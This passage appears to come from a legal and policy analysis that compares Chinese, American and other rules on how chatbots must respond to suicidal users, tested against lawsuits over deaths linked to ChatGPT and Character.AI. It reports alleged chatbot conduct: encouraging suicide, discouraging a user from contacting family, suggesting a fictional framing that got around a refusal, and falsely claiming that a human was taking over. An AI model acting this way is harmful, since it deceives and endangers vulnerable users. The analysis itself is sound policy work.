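Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected it, and compared the suit to one from the 1980s over an Ozzy Osbourne song. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment go ahead, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. She declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies had agreed "in principle" to settle this and similar cases. Tech Justice Law, a group that brings such suits, still listed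 the case as active in February 2026. If the settlement is final, no court will decide how the conversations affected him.

### Raine: explicit intent and a hundred referrals

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that he told ChatGPT several times between 10 and 21 March that he was going to kill himself, once specifying that night. They allege that ChatGPT gently suggested each time that he seek help, then kept the conversation going. The last of these messages came about three weeks before his death.

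This is explicit intent under any interpretation, so the strongest duties in both texts would have applied. OpenAI could not easily have argued that it thought he was an adult, because ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly stored his age.

OpenAI's legal defense helps to show which duty would have mattered. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says those referrals pointed him to loved ones, other trusted people and crisis hotlines. No other person had joined the conversation, but if these accounts are right, OpenAI had already done roughly what the Draft's second step required many times over, so a better reply template would have added little.

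OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years. These arguments could defeat his parents' claims, but they would be no defence under Article 13 of the Measures, because the duty to intervene begins when a user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, whatever caused the user's distress.

A call to his parents might have helped. Their lawyers quote a message in which he said he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it. He had also tried to let his mother notice the signs of an earlier attempt, but she didn't. A warning from the provider would have told her what he was apparently trying to tell her. But he also wrote that ChatGPT was the only one who knew about his attempts, and he might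 not have told it either if he had expected the provider to call his parents.

Fiction plays a smaller part in this case than some summaries suggest, but it shows a possible gap in the Chinese texts. His parents allege that ChatGPT at first resisted a dangerous question and gave crisis resources, then answered once he wrote that he was "building a character". ChatGPT had suggested that excuse by mentioning that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. His message expresses no intent on its own, but nobody should have believed the excuse after what he had written earlier that month. Neither Chinese text specifies how long a clear statement of intent stays relevant, so a provider could assess each new conversation without considering earlier ones.

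The Raines rely heavily on changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions. Until May 2024, they allege, the model had to refuse requests for self-harm content with a line such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI then told it to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care instead.

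Neither a bare refusal nor an instruction to stay in the conversation would have satisfied the Draft. The refusal offers no comfort or help, and the instruction conflicts with the duty to hand the conversation to a person.

### Did ChatGPT tell Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over?

These duties would almost certainly have changed the outcome for Shamblin, who was 23. His parents' *Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes a message ChatGPT sent him on 4 July 2025, three weeks before his death, that includes the words "i'm letting a human take over from here". The message described this human as someone trained to support people through such moments. When Shamblin asked whether ChatGPT could really do that, it replied that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation got heavy.

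OpenAI's statements support the chatbot's account of its own functions, which would be poor evidence alone because models often make such things up. In August 2025 the company was still considering a network of professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT. The complaint also alleges that the same promise appeared five times on the night he died and that nobody came.

The complaint calls the message a broken pop-up. But its mostly lower-case wording closely resembles ChatGPT's other replies to him, so the model may have written it instead of displaying a fixed text. That would support the Draft's reply templates, because an inspector could have read the message before launch and asked who the trained human was.

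A false promise of this kind may be worse than saying nothing, because a person who thinks help is coming has a reason to wait instead of calling someone else. It would clearly have breached the Draft's takeover duty. The Draft also banned false promises that seriously affect a user's behaviour. The Measures no longer require a provider to supply a human, but falsely promising one could hardly count as assistance.

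### Would a real takeover have reached him in time?

On 2 June, Shamblin wrote that he had thought about "the other way out" every day for about two months. His parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline only twice in the nearly four hours of conversation that followed. Because he had not stated an intention, neither the Draft nor the Measures would have led to a call. The Draft would have required a reply template and an offer of professional support, and the Measures would probably have required only a calming message.

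The clear statement came on the night of 24 July. Soon after the conversation began, at about 11:35 pm, he allegedly wrote that he was alone in his car, had left a note, and would kill himself when he had finished his drinks. Unlike many people in a crisis, he stayed online and kept replying for more than four hours, until the conversation ended at 4:11 am. According to the complaint, his delays were a sign that he was undecided. Even if the software had detected nothing until his first farewell, at 3:54, a responder who joined within two minutes would have had 15 minutes with him.

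For Shamblin, the two Chinese texts differ most in whether anyone could have contacted his family. Under the Draft, a human would have joined the conversation but might have had nobody to call, whereas the Measures appear to require every adult user to provide a contact. Shamblin might well have named one of his parents, who say they were close to him when he opened his account in October 2023, but by July 2025 he had stopped answering their calls.

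His parents had just moved to Nevada and he was in Texas, but in June his phone was still sharing its location with them. If he had left that setting on, they could have told the local police where to look, which a hotline or an OpenAI employee probably couldn't have done.

His parents had already intervened, however. On 17 June they saw that his phone hadn't moved for days and asked the police to check on him. He told ChatGPT about the visit as soon as the officers had gone. According to the complaint, it called the check "violating" and later praised him for not answering his father's calls. He died 38 days after the visit. If a provider contacts a family but leaves the character running, its replies may therefore undo the intervention, and the Measures don't require the provider to pause the character.

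The Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. They also claim the company aided and encouraged a suicide and sold a defective product.

### Lines: a statement made during the attempt

Michael Lines survived and is suing OpenAI himself. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he alleges that GPT-4o, the model Raine and Shamblin also used, encouraged him on the day of his attempt. He also alleges that, minutes before he lost consciousness, he told it what he had done.

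The statement was clear, but it came too late for most of the duties to help. A responder might have needed the remaining minutes just to open the alert and locate him. An emergency contact might have been asleep or in another city. He needed an ambulance, but neither the Draft nor the Measures requires a provider to call one.

Earlier he had asked the model to make his friends and family not miss him, and it allegedly assured him that his absence would change very little. That request is a serious warning sign but not a statement of intent, so it falls under the Draft's middle step, which the CAC dropped.

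### Connecticut: delusion and danger to someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the house they shared in Greenwich. Her estate alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. A bank brought the suit as her executor, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*.

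The chats that have become public do not appear to include any plan to kill anyone. Without a clear statement, the Draft would have required "necessary measures" if his state counted as extreme emotion or addiction. Under the Measures, he would have received calming content, which seems unlikely to have made much difference to a man who believed that people around him were plotting against him.

The contact duty could have gone badly wrong here. A man who lives with his mother may well name her as his emergency contact. A warning might have led her to leave the house or call a doctor, although it would have been about his safety rather than hers. If he had found out about the warning, he might have taken it as proof that she was working against him.

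The model in this case needed to avoid agreeing with the user's delusions. The bans on emotional manipulation in the two Chinese texts come closest to requiring that, though a provider could argue that agreeing with a user is not manipulation.

Soelberg's estate has filed a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt the suit because of the state case, but he refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case centres on the killing of Adams and the federal one on Soelberg's suicide. China's duties set out a detailed response for the suicide but hardly anything for the killing.

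In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under the draft rules, a Chinese provider could not argue that it had no duty to warn about a user who had clearly stated that he would kill himself, but it probably could about a user planning a shooting.

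### A case in which a human did review the account

A woman in California sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her while he used it to harass her. She claims that OpenAI's software deactivated his account in August 2025 for dangerous content, and that a safety team member restored it the next day. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

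Nobody in this case had announced a suicide, so it is a poor match for Article 11 of the Draft. But it does test the assumption behind the human takeover, that a person will judge better than software. If her account is accurate, the software made the right decision and a person reversed it. The Draft required no crisis training for the human who took over, and an untrained employee with a queue of alerts might have made a similar mistake with Shamblin.

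### What had OpenAI's systems flagged?

The Raine complaint is the most detailed. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for several kinds of harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

So the software detected the crisis. Even a provider that ignored every score below 90% to limit false alarms would have had 23 alerts to review. On these figures, OpenAI mainly failed to act, and better detection would not have fixed that.

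But detection also failed. The last image he uploaded, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. A system that scores each item separately can make that mistake, but one that also used context from the previous month should have avoided it.

High scores don't establish that anyone at OpenAI saw them. Under the Draft, a company could argue that it had "discovered" nothing if its software recorded a score that no employee read. If regulators accepted this argument, companies would be safest never looking at the scores. The argument would be much weaker under the Measures, which impose a stricter duty to identify risks.

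In Shamblin's case, the best evidence of detection is ChatGPT's false message that a human was taking over, since something must have recognised the danger to produce it, but the recognition was erratic. In the last 17 minutes, Shamblin allegedly wrote some version of a final goodbye at least eight times. ChatGPT answered the first two with affectionate farewells, the next five by promising that a human would take over, and the last with another farewell.

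OpenAI's tests may have hidden this weakness. The Raines' lawyers point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers used single prompts. When OpenAI later tested it with multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. The model both young men were using would have passed a Chinese technical standard that used only single messages.

### Would the Measures have covered ChatGPT?

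Four of the five cases in the table involve ChatGPT, a general assistant. The Draft's wording was probably broad enough to cover it, but the Measures might exempt it as a study or work tool.

Both young men first used ChatGPT to study. Raine asked about geometry and chemistry, and Shamblin's first question was a computer science exercise. When Shamblin asked ChatGPT how it was going in November 2023, it replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. At that point, almost any lawyer would have considered the service exempt from the draft rules.

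By March 2025, Raine was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. On Shamblin's last night, it told him "i love you" five times and called him "bro" more than sixty times. In both cases it drew on stored memories of earlier conversations. Three of the four features that 董 and 汪 suggest looking for seem to be present: a long-running interaction, adaptation to the user's history, and emotional replies that go well beyond the task. The fourth, a main purpose of building something like a human relationship, is doubtful.

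Both users had downloaded the same product, which gradually became a companion as the model changed and because of what they chose to talk about. A provider that classified its service only at launch would have misclassified it in both cases. The Measures would therefore protect users like these only if regulators judge how a product interacts with its users rather than how it is labelled.

Now that Doubao and Qwen no longer offer companions, ByteDance and Alibaba can argue more easily that their ordinary chatbots are exempt. But those chatbots are much more like the one Raine and Shamblin used than Maoxiang or Xingye are.

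### Would the content ban have been enough?

Several of the alleged replies closely match what Article 8 of the Measures forbids. ChatGPT offered to help Raine write a farewell letter and told him he did not owe anyone his survival. It complimented Shamblin on his farewell note, and when he said he would miss his brother's graduation, it replied that this was only a matter of timing.

Preventing such replies is also less intrusive than the other duties, because it doesn't involve contacting relatives and a false alarm blocks only one message. For Shamblin, a model that didn't encourage him might have mattered as much as a responder.

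But OpenAI already had a rule of this kind. According to the Raines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to "encourage or enable self-harm". If the allegations are true, the model did so anyway. A legal ban would have added a penalty and perhaps more testing, and those might have led OpenAI to find the problem earlier, but the ban alone would not have ensured that the model followed the rule.

### How far can this reasoning go?

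The cases are a biased sample. Families sue after a death or serious injury, so every call that a provider didn't make looks like a missed chance. The lawsuits don't include users whom a call would have frightened, exposed or driven away from the service, or users who stated an intention but were safe the next morning without intervention. Some people also survive an attempt, as Lines did without a call to his family. If the provider had called them, it could easily have claimed a rescue it had not made.

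The users would also have behaved differently under different rules. Raine and Shamblin wrote freely to a chatbot they believed would tell no one. If a notice at registration had said that staff might read their chats and call their parents, Raine might have attributed everything to a fictional character from the start, and Shamblin might have chosen another app.

The time available to intervene is a firmer guide than speculation about how people would have responded. Three weeks is enough for parents to remove dangers from the house, find a doctor and stay close to their son. Four hours is enough for a conversation and a police search, and a few minutes is enough, at best, for an ambulance. On that basis, the case for contacting the family is strongest for Raine, who was a minor, lived with his parents and seems to have wanted them to notice. The case for a human takeover is strongest for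 Shamblin, who was cut off from his family but still answering messages, and had asked for the human that ChatGPT promised.

### Where do the lawsuits stand?

Raine, Shamblin and the Adams estate's suit are now part of one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) set up on 3 February. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that it began with twelve cases. By July there were about two dozen, and the judge was only starting to plan how to handle them. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported then that the number could reach 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. There seems to have been no ruling on the facts by December 2026.

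A Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*, so California courts may also end up deciding cases about users in other countries. In October, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

If any of these cases reaches trial, OpenAI's internal records would be the most useful evidence for judging China's rules. They could show whether an employee ever saw the 377 flags on Raine's messages, and what produced the message telling Shamblin that a human would take over.

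## How do other countries' laws treat the same situation?

China's Draft appears to be the only official text that would have required a human to enter a chatbot conversation when a user said they intended to die. American state laws require the software to refer the user to a crisis line. Neither California nor New York makes providers contact an adult's family. Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia mostly restrict harmful output and let the company decide how to respond to a crisis.

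| Law | Detection | Crisis referral | Human responder | Contact with family | Public reporting | Penalty | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Draft (never in force) | Be able to recognise users' states | Reply template and professional support at high risk | Yes, after explicit intent | Guardian or emergency contact | None | Warning, then suspension of the service | None of its own |
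| China, Measures | Promptly identify risks | Encouragement to seek help | Optional | Guardian or emergency contact | None | Up to 200,000 yuan; order to stop the service | None of its own |
| California, SB 243 | Implied by the referral duty | Yes | No | No | Yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 | No fine in the law itself | Yes: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |
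| California, SB 1119 (children, from July 2027) | Implied by the crisis protocol | Yes | No | A linked parent, or direct access to a crisis line instead | Safety policy; audits are confidential | Public prosecutors can sue | Yes, for actual harm to a child |
| New York | "Reasonable efforts" | Yes | No | No | None | Up to $15,000 a day | No |

The American laws have a lower threshold than the Measures but require a weaker response. If Lin, the invented user who lost her savings, wrote in New York or California that she had been thinking about suicide, the provider would have to refer her to a crisis line. In China she might get only a calming message. If she then wrote that she was going to kill herself tonight, the American provider would have to refer her again, while the Chinese one would have to contact someone she knew.

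### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

The definition probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, because it depends on what a chatbot can do. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people use ChatGPT for more than that. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. 董 and 汪 propose almost the same exemption for China.

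An operator (the law's term for a provider) may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. This applies to adults as well as children, whether or not they have stated a plan. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

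That duty may be fairly easy to meet. An operator could argue that the law requires it to *maintain* a protocol, so one conversation in which the model did not follow the protocol is no violation. OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT directed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times, so the company might have satisfied the referral part of SB 243 even if his parents' other allegations are true.

Operators must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must always give this notice to users they know to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

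From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The office will post the data online. The counts will be hard to interpret because a company that reports more referrals than another may have better detection or simply more users. The law doesn't require operators to report how many crises they missed or what happened after a referral.

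Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages. Xin Yanyan (辛), citing a committee analysis of the bill, writes that plaintiffs must show something like self-harm, worsening mental health or a diagnosable psychological injury. A user who never saw a hotline number but came to no harm would therefore probably have no claim.

The first version of the bill was stricter. Xin recounts that it would have restricted rewards designed to keep minors chatting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak. The bill would also have required outside audits, which business groups opposed as costly. The legislature removed both provisions. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the bill lost some supporters because self-reporting replaced the audits and new exemptions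 were added.

### New York's companion law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's. Its definition, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt
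- sustaining a dialogue about the user's personal matters

A company might avoid New York's law by preventing its chatbot from asking "How are you feeling?" unprompted, although that question could reveal that a user is in danger. The law also exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant has a better argument that it is not covered in New York than in California.

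New York's law requires the protocol to include reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm, and a referral to a service such as the 988 crisis line. It defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death". Every user must also be told at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must be repeated at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

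New York's attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 for each day of violation, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Two days at that rate roughly equal the largest fine in China's Measures, and a full year would cost about $5.5 million. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that individuals cannot sue under the law. Xin writes that lawmakers had planned a general right to sue but withdrew it over fears of excessive litigation. Companies don't have to report their referrals to the state, so outsiders may learn little about compliance unless the attorney general brings a case.

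### Adam's Law: a parent or a hotline

In September 2026 California adopted a second law, named after Adam Raine. It adds protections for children, most of which start on 1 July 2027 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things:

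- Notify the parent, if the parent's account is linked to the child's and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child. The operator must tell the child that it is doing so.
- Give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline.

The final text of the California law lets operators offer the helpline instead of alerting a parent. An earlier version required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Some coverage missed the helpline option, including Lecher (2026), who reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators would have to alert parents.

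The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. Although this duty applies only after such harm, it could have helped Raine, who had allegedly told ChatGPT about earlier attempts. But OpenAI might dispute what it "knew", as a provider under the Draft could have disputed what it had "discovered". The operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help a family that later sues.

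The exception for dangerous parents addresses a problem that the Measures do not resolve. An operator could refer a girl whose father hits her to the helpline without messaging him. But the exception depends on the operator knowing about the danger at home. Also, a parent who never linked an account may hear nothing before a child is hurt.

SB 1119 is also meant to keep children from becoming attached to chatbots. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, half of Raine's alleged four hours a day, and the chatbot cannot carry memories from one conversation into the next. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

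This law also provides for outside audits, but the public won't see the reports. The attorney general can request them for cause and must keep them confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general publish a yearly report on the audits (CalMatters, 2026).

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special notices for minors, but the replacement notices don't start until July 2027. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January, so unless another provision delays the deletion, neither law will require break reminders for children in the first half of 2027. The duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service stays in force throughout.

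### The other state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 US states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Oregon's and Washington's, both passed in March 2026, take effect first, on 1 January, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

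All 12 require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer users to help. Several also cover violence towards others, for which neither Chinese text sets out a clear response. Connecticut also prohibits offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions. BakerHostetler notes that Washington's law lets private individuals sue.

Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon address users who remain in danger after seeing a hotline number. They require procedures for escalating the response to repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, operators must use clinical best practices to decide how the AI provides "additional intervention" when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. A company whose AI only kept repeating the same referral would find that hard to defend.

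### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

No US federal law on companion chatbots and suicide appears to have passed by December 2026, though Tobey and colleagues reported in September that Congress was considering several proposals. The GUARD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senator Josh Hawley and others, would ban AI companions for minors and allow fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide. The CHAT Act, also introduced in 2025, would require companies to tell a parent immediately when a minor expresses suicidal ideation, much like the contact duty in China. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

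The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they assess and limit harm to children. The orders were meant to collect information and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings.

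The FTC confirmed a newer investigation in September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. That investigation is about the risks and safety incidents of advanced AI models, so it is not the outcome of the companion inquiry.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

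The EU's AI Act has no rule on what a chatbot must do when a user expresses suicidal intent. It requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It also bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, where these distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine for breaking this ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A companion chatbot that pressed a user towards self-harm might breach the ban, but one that ignored a suicidal message probably wouldn't. The Act's "human oversight" duty, which applies to systems classed as high-risk, requires people to supervise the system but doesn't require them to respond to its users.

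Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to deal with illegal content that encourages suicide and to keep suicide and self-harm content away from children. Parliament wrote it for search engines and for sites where users share content, so it fits chatbots poorly. A platform on which users publish characters is probably covered, but a private chatbot that does not search the web may not be. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the illegal content duties. Those duties concern what a service shows people. The closest thing to a crisis response is a recommendation in the regulator Ofcom's code that large search engines display helpline information when someone searches about suicide.

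In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require providers of AI companions to keep children from having sexual conversations or conversations about suicide or self-harm, if necessary by checking ages. Companies that disobey a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes resemble Article 8 of the Measures more than Article 13, and they don't appear to require anyone to contact a user's family.

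### Does any other law require a human to step in?

The California and New York statutes do not require a human to join the conversation. Software can detect the danger, show the hotline number and, in California, message a child's parent. SB 1119 comes closest to requiring a human, because its direct connection lets a child reach a person at 988. But the child has to choose to connect, and the responder talks to them on the hotline instead of taking over the chat from the chatbot.

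The escalation rules are the most likely place to find a stronger duty. Oregon's rule covers what the *AI* provides, so an operator could comply by making its software more persistent. Tobey and colleagues do not describe any of the 12 laws as requiring a human takeover, although Colorado or Georgia could conceivably interpret severe cases as requiring one. Since China dropped its takeover requirement in April 2026, no country seems to have tried one.

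### Prescribed measures or the threat of lawsuits

Singer and Sheehan argue that California and China share many safeguards but enforce them differently. California relies largely on disclosure and on users' power to sue, so companies can choose how to reduce the risk but may have to pay if they fail. China prescribes more of the measures itself and has the CAC supervise them. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may suit continuing harms to individuals, while technical requirements may suit larger threats. They add that neither model has been tested at scale.

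Their suggestion would favour the Californian model, since suicide harms individuals. But damages can't restore a life, so the threat of liability has to make companies act beforehand.

Xin argues that the American and Chinese approaches differ more fundamentally in how they view users. In her account, the American approach, which she calls "procedural defence" (程序防御), treats AI as a neutral tool and the user as a rational adult who decides what kind of relationship to have with it. The law requires that users be told they are talking to software and otherwise intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. She says the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and belong to a network of relatives and social obligations, so it tries to build social values into the product and calls on the family in an emergency.

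The duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact supports Xin's reading, because an American operator can give Lin a phone number and do nothing more, while a Chinese one has to involve someone from her life. But Xin's main evidence is the Draft, and the CAC later dropped both the human takeover requirement and the ban on simulating older users' relatives.

Her contrast also fits the American laws of 2025 better than those of 2026. SB 1119 limits how long children can chat and what kind of relationship a chatbot can offer them, which goes well beyond warning them that it is a machine. Meanwhile, the CAC has given companies more freedom to choose how they intervene. The remaining differences between the two countries' rules are largest for adults.

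### How have courts treated chatbot output?

The American model depends on courts accepting these claims. Product liability lets people recover damages for harm from a defective product, sometimes without proving that the maker was careless. Companies can argue that a chatbot is a service, or that the First Amendment protects its words as speech.

Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling in the Garcia case is the best-known decision on both points. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app's design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. A missing age check is easily classed as a design defect, but an affectionate reply to a suicidal boy is harder to classify because it is part of a conversation, yet the company designed the system that wrote it.

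Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first case in which a court formally rejected a free speech defence for AI. That overstates the ruling, since Conway was only deciding whether the lawsuit could continue and left open whether the output is speech. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling, and no appeals court will review it if the settlement is final.

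Xin and colleagues also write that the court narrowed the use of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The ruling is weak authority on that point, because the company's motion to dismiss does not seem to have relied on Section 230. The argument against immunity is still strong, because a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model, not from another user. The case is less clear when a user wrote the character's personality.

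The Raine case could resolve more legal questions, because ChatGPT is a general assistant and OpenAI is contesting the claims. The company argues, among other things, that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. If courts widely accepted that defence, it would apply to most of the users crisis duties are meant to protect.

Legislators can avoid some of these disputes. A plaintiff under SB 243 has to prove a violation and an injury but doesn't need to show that the chatbot is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

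### Where each model is weakest

China's fines for missing a crisis are small, but the CAC's offices can stop a service themselves, while New York's attorney general has to go to court. China's lack of public data on interventions is a more serious weakness than its small fines, though the public will learn only slightly more from California's referral counts. People have learned much more from American lawsuits, including how often OpenAI's software allegedly flagged Raine's messages, and China has no comparable source.

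Lawsuits are slow, however. The parties in the Garcia case agreed to settle almost two years after the boy's death, before any trial, and the Raines still seem to be waiting for a ruling on the facts. Companies acted sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors while Garcia's case was pending. Press coverage and the FTC's inquiry added to the pressure, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause of these changes.

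A lawsuit also needs someone to bring it. If an isolated adult dies and no relative reads the chats, the company may face no claim. A Chinese regulator could discover the same failure with a test account before anyone was hurt, but there is no public record that one has tried.
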